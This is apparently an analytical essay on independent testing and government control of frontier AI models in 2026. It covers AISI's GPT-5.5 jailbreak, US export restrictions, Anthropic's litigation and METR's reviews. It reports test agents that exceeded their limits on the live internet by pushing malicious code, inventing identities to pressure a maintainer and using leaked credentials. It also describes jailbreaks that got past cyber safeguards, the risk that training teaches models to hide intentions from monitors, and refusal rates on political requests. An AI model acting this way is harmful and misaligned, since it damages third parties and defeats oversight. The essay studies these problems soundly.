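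The AI Safety Institute (2024) said it would publish only a selection of its results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with private evaluators. The contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy. The excerpts don't cover the government institutes, so they don't show whether OpenAI could have stopped AISI from publishing a bad result.

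### Two accounts of the same tests

OpenAI published the bad result itself in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which summarises AISI's tests. AISI later gave its own account, which The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

The system card and AISI's account give slightly different figures for GPT-5.5's capability. On AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, the success rate is 66.7% in the system card and 71.4% in AISI's account. All the published percentages fit a set of 21 puzzles with five attempts at each, and if that was the set, the two rates differ by five attempts out of 105. On The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network that Mythos had been the first to take over, the card reports one success in ten attempts and AISI reports two. Neither difference matters much. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 45%, and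 two in ten with a rate between 3% and 56%. According to both accounts, the network had no active defenders and GPT-5.5 failed on the simulated industrial plant.

Mythos had scored 68.6% on the puzzles and completed the network three times in ten. The similarity doesn't show that Anthropic could have skipped its extra caution, although The Decoder read it that way. The Mythos network result came from an early checkpoint weaker than the version Anthropic's partners were using. Moreover, the case for selling GPT-5.5 to everyone depended on how well its safeguards held, and the scores measure only how well a model attacks.

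The accounts agree on what happened with the safeguards. AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, a single technique that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. However, the version it gave AISI to check had a configuration problem, and OpenAI released the model without AISI being able to verify whether the final configuration worked.

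### Capable, broken, repaired

The GPT-5.5 system card makes three separate claims about the model's safety, and the evidence for them is very uneven. A reader could easily merge the claims into one overall impression.

One is that the model is capable of serious hacking, and this claim is well supported. OpenAI, AISI, CAISI and the security company Irregular all tested it. Irregular found that GPT-5.5 solved 7 of its 11 long attack scenarios, compared with 5 for GPT-5.4. CAISI found improvement over earlier GPT models on standard tests, although its experts saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex when they probed the model by hand. The testers used different methods and disagreed somewhat about the size of the gain, but none found that the model had got worse.

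Another is that the safeguards AISI tested had failed. AISI had direct evidence because it had broken them, and OpenAI confirmed the result in its own document, even though doing so was against its commercial interest.

OpenAI held all the evidence for the claim that mattered to the public, that the released safeguards work. The company reported that outside experts had attacked the safeguards in several campaigns, and that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from those campaigns. A repair should at least block known attacks, and doing so is little evidence that it would block new ones. OpenAI did not report how many campaigns there were or how long the experts spent on them, and it did not say that AISI's jailbreak was among those blocked.

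The claim could still be true, because OpenAI also monitors accounts and can restrict or ban those that look dangerous. A real attacker with a working jailbreak would therefore have to avoid detection too. But no outsider had confirmed the claim when the model went on sale. After that, users could disprove it by finding a new jailbreak, but they had no way to confirm it.

At least three configurations were called GPT-5.5: the one whose safeguards AISI broke, the faulty one it received later, and the one customers got. The underlying model may have been identical in all three. Safeguards are largely software around the model, and a developer can change them in hours, before or after release. Findings about safeguards therefore go out of date much faster than findings about capability, and even a successful check by AISI would have covered only the configuration in place that day.

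OpenAI seems to recognise the general problem. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which it published five weeks after the release, asks evaluators to state which kind of claim they are testing and exactly which system, including its safeguards. The playbook uses AISI's jailbreak as an example of good testing but doesn't mention that AISI never verified the fix.

OpenAI could have closed the gap fairly easily by sending AISI a working copy of the final configuration, letting the team replay the old jailbreak, and giving it at least another six hours to look for a new one. A failed second attempt would have been the first independent evidence in favour of the safeguards, though not proof that they were sound. This would probably have delayed OpenAI by a few days. The delay would have been worth it for a model that could sometimes take over a simulated company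 network unaided, but the decision was OpenAI's alone.

### Who should make the decision

In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim, who edits the newsletter Transformer, argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier developers should not be the ones to decide whether to release their models. He granted that GPT-5.5 might be perfectly safe and praised the companies for letting governments test their models at all. But models now pose risks to national security, he argued, and the public had only OpenAI's word that the repaired safeguards worked. AISI had been unable to check them, and if it had checked and found another flaw, OpenAI would have had no obligation to listen.

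The case supports most of this argument. It shows that a developer can release a model before an independent check is finished, and that nobody can make it wait. It doesn't show who should decide instead, or by what standard, and Hashim doesn't say. A narrower rule would also have dealt with the problem he describes. It would require developers to let an independent tester finish checking the final configuration and to publish the result before release, but leave the decision with the company. OpenAI could still have released GPT-5.5 if it had failed the check, but the failure would have been public.

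Supporters of voluntary testing can point to its speed. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and it was the only government body outside the United States with access. Cooperation also gives testers things that are hard to specify in a statute. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The most important benefit may be candour, because a company has less reason to hide a weakness from a tester who will help repair it than from an official who might block the product. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (the experts who play the attackers), told The Indian Express that companies "actually strengthen their system with us."

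The GPT-5.5 case supports the point about candour, because OpenAI disclosed an embarrassing failure that it might have disputed if the failure could have stopped the launch. The case gives less support to the argument from speed. Testing was quick because the release date was close, and when something went wrong with the final version, there was no time left to fix it.

Voluntary access can also disappear. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Politico reported in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. AISI wrote in a letter that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's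 Gemini 4 Argon. He did not confirm that AISI had lost access more widely, but he conceded that a country dependent on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports. A British law might have made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not have overruled the US government.

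### Why a state laboratory can lack state authority

A government body can be an independent evaluator and still have no state authority, because public funding alone doesn't give a laboratory legal powers. Similarly, Britain's air accident investigators are civil servants who can establish why an aircraft crashed and recommend changes, but a separate regulator decides whether that type of aircraft may fly.

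AISI said in 2024 that it was "not a regulator" and was not responsible for developers' release decisions. It has also said that its tests are not "government safety certificates". The British government has so far not given it regulatory powers. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* records. The governing Labour Party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but the legislative programme of May 2026 included no bill to introduce them, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. In August Narayan said he would consider making pre-release tests compulsory if that became necessary, according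 to ITPro's *Reports*.

AISI's independence is also limited, because it needs the goodwill of the companies it tests and answers to a government that wants AI investment. CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact within the US government. These pressures could lead a tester to soften its findings. They don't seem to have done so with GPT-5.5, since AISI reported both the jailbreak and its own failure to verify the repair.

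### When the tests reached the live internet

Expanding independent testing can also create risks. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test in which an AI agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several online identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems on 28 July 2026, and AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. It has found no evidence of real-world harm.

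AISI had run the test 122 times across seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs, which is still compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. These figures are uncertain because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view.

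The agents did not break out of their test environment. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. It had not told the agents what they were allowed to do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

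Irregular had a different kind of accident at about the same time. A configuration error connected its tests to the internet, though they were meant to be offline and Irregular had told the models that they had no connection. One model had to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. The model broke into the real site and then used credentials it found there. Both incidents were separate from the Hugging Face break-in.

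Experts drew different lessons. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected to talk of AI "going rogue", because people had told these systems to hack and had given them the means. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but was alarmed that agents from several developers kept choosing unauthorised routes. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that "you just don't test without monitoring". Martin's point is the most useful for anyone designing tests. AISI wasn't monitoring the test itself, so it caught its agents through general network monitoring, three days after the behaviour began.

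A capability test run with the model's filters on and its internet access off may underestimate what an attacker could do, but turning the filters off and the internet on makes the test dangerous. Every additional outside tester adds another place where a powerful model runs without its usual protections, and most evaluators have far less money and security expertise than AISI. A rule that required many independent tests would therefore also need to specify how to run them.

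AISI has said it will restrict internet access, monitor its tests in real time and check that each task has a legitimate solution. OpenAI is reviewing how it agrees the scope of outside tests and how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. A review is clearly necessary, but it also gives the developer more say over how outsiders may test its models, so somebody other than the developers should write the common standard. Simulation can partly solve the problem. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had, but this time the projects were simulated.

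## The US release restrictions of June 2026 and the fear of censorship

The US government kept Anthropic's newest public model off the market from 12 to 30 June 2026, and on 26 June it began deciding which customers could use OpenAI's. Two months earlier, British testers had been unable to hold back GPT-5.5. American officials showed that a government could stop a release, but they didn't publish their evidence or say what a developer would have to do to satisfy them.

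### From a voluntary programme to a licence requirement

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He had called off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it.

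The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined and that major developers could decline to take part.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the framework existed. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off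 for everyone but kept its older models available.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. He lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers got it back the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique that had worried officials, but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for joint research.

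OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June but, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners, about 20 according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI says it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which sounds voluntary. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". According to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026), the White House cleared the model after technical testing, and OpenAI set the public release for 9 July.

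### An export without a shipment

Lutnick used export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. His letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He finds the authority plausible but doubts that it covers everything the department ordered.

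It is unclear whether giving a foreigner access to Fable counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably qualify, but Fable users receive only answers to their prompts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

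The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by asking it enough questions and training another model on the answers, as Anthropic has warned. The law review essay compares this with compiled software, which the deemed-export rule exempts even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead treat dangerous answers themselves as controlled technology, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not identify any such answers.

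The letter is also a poor match for the regulation it cited. That regulation concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but Lutnick restricted nationals of every country. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent him twelve questions, published as Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision, the criteria for lifting the restrictions, and whether the department had judged other models by the same standard.

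In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

### The case for acting

The report that alarmed officials came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

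David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's account. According to Rozenshtein's summary, he said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon usable, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that they had imposed the controls as a last resort when the company refused. Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said it followed the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

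Anthropic had said publicly in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, and Fable 5 ran on a model of the same class. An official who believed that claim had good reason to worry about a weakness in the safeguards. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), said the company had itself written the legal argument for the controls.

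Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. In the company's tests, less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that recalling products over such findings would halt new releases by every frontier developer.

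These tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique could expose, because a bypass that works on easy flaws might also work on hard ones. A tester would have to try it on code with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it published don't include that test. The government hasn't published a test showing that the technique did expose such abilities.

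Even if the danger was real, restricting foreigners was an odd remedy. The letter would have let an American criminal use the jailbreak while barring a British security team from using the model for defence. The restriction made more sense as a way to keep the model from foreign intelligence services, but Lutnick did not need to include allies or Anthropic's engineers to do that.

### Licensing without requirements

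When Trump signed the June order, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who worked on the administration's AI strategy, argued that its voluntary programme would become compulsory in practice. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written after the GPT-5.6 announcement, he says events proved him right. Ball has a tie to OpenAI, whose product was then awaiting approval, and the essay opens with a note that it does not represent the company's views.

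Ball mainly complains that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get permission. He thought the administration didn't know either, so officials would refuse every request until they had a standard. Even then, the standard might be classified, and a bad one could be obsolete within months. Delay is expensive because developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Delay also slows learning about safeguards, which developers improve by observing widespread use. Ball accepts that the security risks are serious and says he warned about them while in government.

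His prediction of blanket refusals was wrong. Fable 5 returned within days and GPT-5.6 went on general release soon afterwards, although the government had published no standard. The complaint about unpredictability was better founded. Anthropic faced a licence requirement and OpenAI an informal request, and neither could point to a rule from which it could have predicted its treatment. Kessler's answer to a question about what would happen if a developer did not take part also supported Ball's description of the programme as voluntary only in name. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

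In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht expects governments to take control of powerful AI whatever critics of government control say, and he thinks they have real security reasons to do so. But he worries that intelligence agencies or a few political appointees will end up with the power. Early access makes this easier even without a formal veto, because an agency that gets a model before release can delay it by testing slowly. Leicht reports that the White House declined to publish the framework that was supposed to govern such access.

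He proposes to spread the power more widely. Civilian agencies should share it with the intelligence agencies so that political oversight remains possible. Congress should pass a law soon, even a minimal one, to limit what the executive can do alone. Evaluators outside government should become good enough that officials cannot claim to be the only experts. He also likes the idea of an incident investigator that could demand records but not regulate.

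The first of these ideas, moving decisions away from the NSA, would not have prevented the June controls, because they came from the Commerce Department, a civilian agency. A law from Congress would have been more likely to prevent them if it had specified when the department could act and what it had to show. Outside evaluators could have checked Amazon's claim, but only with access to Amazon's report and Fable's safeguards, which the companies controlled.

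CAISI, the government's own testing body, was poorly equipped for the job. In April, according to Transformer, the administration lined up Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run it, then changed its mind while he was joining. Ball writes that the staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed the Mythos announcement and could not communicate with other agencies. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) puts its staff at about 30.

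Yet when a member of Congress asked Kessler who had analysed the risk, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment applied to the old safeguards, it undercuts the reason for the shutdown. But outsiders have only Anthropic's one-sentence summary of CAISI's findings, and they don't know whether CAISI examined Amazon's report before Lutnick sent his letter.

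### Deciding who may use a model

People who call these measures censorship may mean that the state decides who can use a model, or that it influences what models say. The evidence for these two claims is very different.

In June the US government decided who could use certain models. It barred foreigners from two of them, then approved organisations by name, and for a time approved OpenAI's customers. EFF, a digital rights group, considers this a restriction on speech. In the 1990s it fought export controls on encryption software and helped establish in court that code is a form of expression. It argues that people now need AI models to communicate and create, and that export controls without clear standards are easy to abuse.

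That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that officials were suppressing ideas. Lutnick's stated concern was military intelligence, and Anthropic's other models kept answering questions throughout. The motive is still open to suspicion. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the controls on a company he was already fighting in court, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later make it less likely that the whole policy was a vendetta, though the government treated Anthropic much more harshly than OpenAI.

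### Influencing what models say

In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It required agencies to buy only language models that met principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It treated diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that compromised those principles. A vendor that broke these terms could lose its contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

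The order covers government purchases, and any customer may specify what it wants. But developers often sell the same model to everyone, so a condition on federal sales could change the answers the public gets. The order is evidence of pressure, but showing that it changed any answers would require comparing a model's output before and after the order, or obtaining records of what officials asked for.

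The Pentagon put more direct pressure on Anthropic. It wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026 Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days and prohibited contractors from using it in defence work. Hegseth relied on two statutes, which led to separate lawsuits in California and Washington.

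Anthropic won in California, where Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March and set the designation aside on 27 August. She wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), after the government had submitted its justification, that "The record is slim." ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she concluded officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government.

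The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The statute in the California case requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the statute in the Washington case applies to "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. The court had "no quarrel" with the California result, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but it rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law describes.

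On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, list as still open in November. The administration opposes a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

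Lin's ruling is the best evidence that the government punished an AI developer for speech, though that speech was the company's own criticism, not its model's political answers. The Washington ruling may matter more for safety, because it allows the government to exclude a developer over restrictions built into its model. The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in knowing that its software will work in an emergency. But MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national security officials warned in a court filing that developers could not promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation.

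The most useful evidence on what models say about governments is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*. The Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place, it gave every model seven requests about each of four leaders or institutions, and made each request five times. It obtained 13,524 of the 14,000 possible answers. It sent the requests in English from an Australian address.

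When the Board requested a critical protest flyer or a satirical poem, the models refused 14% of the time for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. When it asked for opinions, they refused 41% of the time for both groups. They refused more than 90% of requests involving violence, with little difference between the groups.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
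|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The gap is large, and the Board's method of identifying refusals agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time. However, the comparison covers only ten places, despite the thousands of answers. Taiwan, which protects political speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate, so local law can't be the whole explanation. The Board tested the models without the cloud providers' extra filters, and its results may not apply to chatbots or to newer versions.

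The Board could not establish why the models behaved this way. Direct government orders probably do not explain most of the pattern, since two Google models facing the same laws gave very different results. Training data or cautious safety training seem more plausible explanations. A model trained to avoid endangering people might refuse to write a flyer that could get a protester in Thailand arrested, even though the person asking was in Australia. The effect on users is similar to censorship, even if no official asked for the refusals.

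The study offers little support for the fear that the US government already controls what models say about it. Some models declined to write a flyer criticising the Saudi crown prince or China's president, citing a general policy on named leaders, but wrote one criticising Trump. The models were tested in March, and the study couldn't detect subtler influence on other subjects. The Board recommends that developers disclose government requests that affect their models' answers, and tell users when such a request or a law has led to a refusal.

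### What separation would have changed

Rasser proposes a statutory agency that would have had 72 hours to check the specific claim in Amazon's report against what it already knew from testing the model before release. It could then have ordered a temporary remedy, with a written determination due within 30 days. For a narrow jailbreak, he suggests a patch and closer monitoring. A serious threat could still have led to an emergency order.

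Published findings would probably have helped most. An evaluator could have run the bypass on easy and difficult code, compared the results with those from other models, and released a summary that left out the technique. Outsiders could then have judged whether Sacks or Anthropic had described the danger correctly, which they still can't do.

A public standard would have helped with the next step, deciding what to do about the finding. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can obtain them. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic is drafting the standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and a smaller developer should not have to pass a test written by its largest rivals. A public body could adopt the criteria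 after consulting more widely. It could keep the test questions secret while publishing the thresholds and the reasons for each decision.

Court review was useful in the designation case because Lin made the government produce its evidence and found very little. But even her provisional order came 23 days after Hegseth's formal determination, which is longer than Fable 5 was offline, and her final ruling took almost six months. Ordinary litigation is therefore too slow to correct a short shutdown, and the Washington ruling shows that a challenge can fail when the statute is broadly worded. Rasser's rule that orders lapse when the government misses a deadline would work faster, since nobody would have to win a lawsuit first.

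Three days of checking could be too long if a jailbreak really did give attackers a powerful weapon. In extreme cases, the agency would need the power to suspend a model before justifying the decision. That power would be open to abuse, but less so than Lutnick's, because the suspension would expire unless an independent body confirmed the danger.

None of this would help if officials ignored the evaluators, as they may have done in June. The US and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, but CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, points out that Washington still acted within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. Officials can also weaken an evaluator by replacing its director, cutting its budget or ordering its staff to stop work. CAISI was especially exposed because it belonged to the department that issued the controls.

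Rasser recommends fixed terms for its leaders and protected funding, which would make that kind of pressure harder to apply. Having several evaluators in different institutions would also make it harder. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, suggests university and nonprofit laboratories with their own computing power, outside both the industry and the intelligence agencies. An official could still overrule all of them, but would have to contradict published findings that Congress and the courts could read. Under Rasser's proposal, a restriction could not continue without an independently validated finding.

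That protection works only if someone is willing to enforce it. Leicht observes that developers comply because they fear provoking something worse. Anthropic obeyed the June letter and negotiated with the officials who had sent it. Legion LegalTech, a customer that said losing access threatened its business, filed the first lawsuit 11 days later. A law that allowed only developers to challenge a restriction would leave enforcement to the companies with the most to lose from antagonizing the government.

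## METR's reviews of Anthropic: what outsiders learn and what stays redacted

The public knows CAISI's findings on Fable 5 only from one sentence that Anthropic wrote about them. Developers usually publish more than that about their own tests, but seldom enough for anyone to check the results. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* (2026) examines whether a reader could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, using only the information released alongside each claim. On the paper's six-field rubric for reproducibility, only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable.

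Most of the rest failed because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully described the test protocol, or outsiders had no access to the context of the test. A claim such as "the model is robust to misuse" could have all three problems if readers can't tell what counts as misuse, how many attempts the testers made or which prompts they used. A claim that fails the rubric may still be true. The audit is a proof of concept with a small sample, so the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%, even if Chaudhury had picked the claims at random.

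Developers could fix vague wording and missing protocols by writing more carefully. Giving the public access to the records is harder, because they may contain attack methods or trade secrets. A developer can instead show them to an outside reviewer, who then tells the public how well they support the claim. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in this way since 2025.

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and reviews developers' safety claims. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's *Updates* reports that the organization raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. With this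 funding, METR can risk displeasing a developer, but it still needs developers to give it access.

### Questions that changed a report

METR first reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, which argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted draft in August 2025, along with a critique by one of Anthropic's internal teams. METR agreed that the risk was low.

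METR's most useful contribution was a checklist of assumptions that it asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that training had not put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. A model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway, and monitors that read the text would miss them. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company looked again when METR asked for details, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nobody could have found the error by reading the public version, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have noticed it before METR asked.

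METR was less able to check whether Anthropic's answers were true. It wanted to compare them with the accounts of employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into newer models. These methods can catch honest mistakes, as they did here, but a developer determined to deceive METR could probably have done so.

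Anthropic also asked METR to judge its redactions. METR considered how large they were, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions small and justified. They covered technical details, such as how Anthropic filters training data, that could plausibly have helped competitors. Where a redaction hid something important to the argument about the models' capabilities, METR recommended a summary, and Anthropic added one.

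An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, mainly because Anthropic had fixed many of the problems by then. Those fixes improved the risk report, but a reader who sees only the final review will underestimate how many problems METR found.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

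### A survey of sixteen employees

METR relied even more heavily on public use in its next review, published on 8 May. That review addressed a different threat, that a model might automate research and development. If AI systems greatly accelerated the development of better ones, dangerous capabilities could appear suddenly. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

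Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It used AI research as an early proxy for other sciences because it understood that field best, and argued that a model that couldn't automate AI research couldn't automate weapons research either. To support the claim about entry-level researchers, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It would once have used test results, but its models had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests.

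The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 1%. Sixteen such answers could therefore have come from people who all thought automation was almost as likely as not, which is far from a very low risk. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

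Five of the 16 participants had initially given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and later wrote that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. However, Anthropic privately told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The company thought this person had "clearly" been answering something else, and counted the missing answer as a no. So 15 people had put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one had given no direct answer.

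One answer out of 16 makes little difference to the risk, but the mistake matters because "none" was the main finding in that part of the report, and only someone with access to the correspondence could have corrected it. Anthropic had disclosed the five initial answers in the model's system card, so a careful reader could have known about the follow-ups but not about the missing answer. METR rated the miscount a significant issue in its original review. It dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text, and published both versions.

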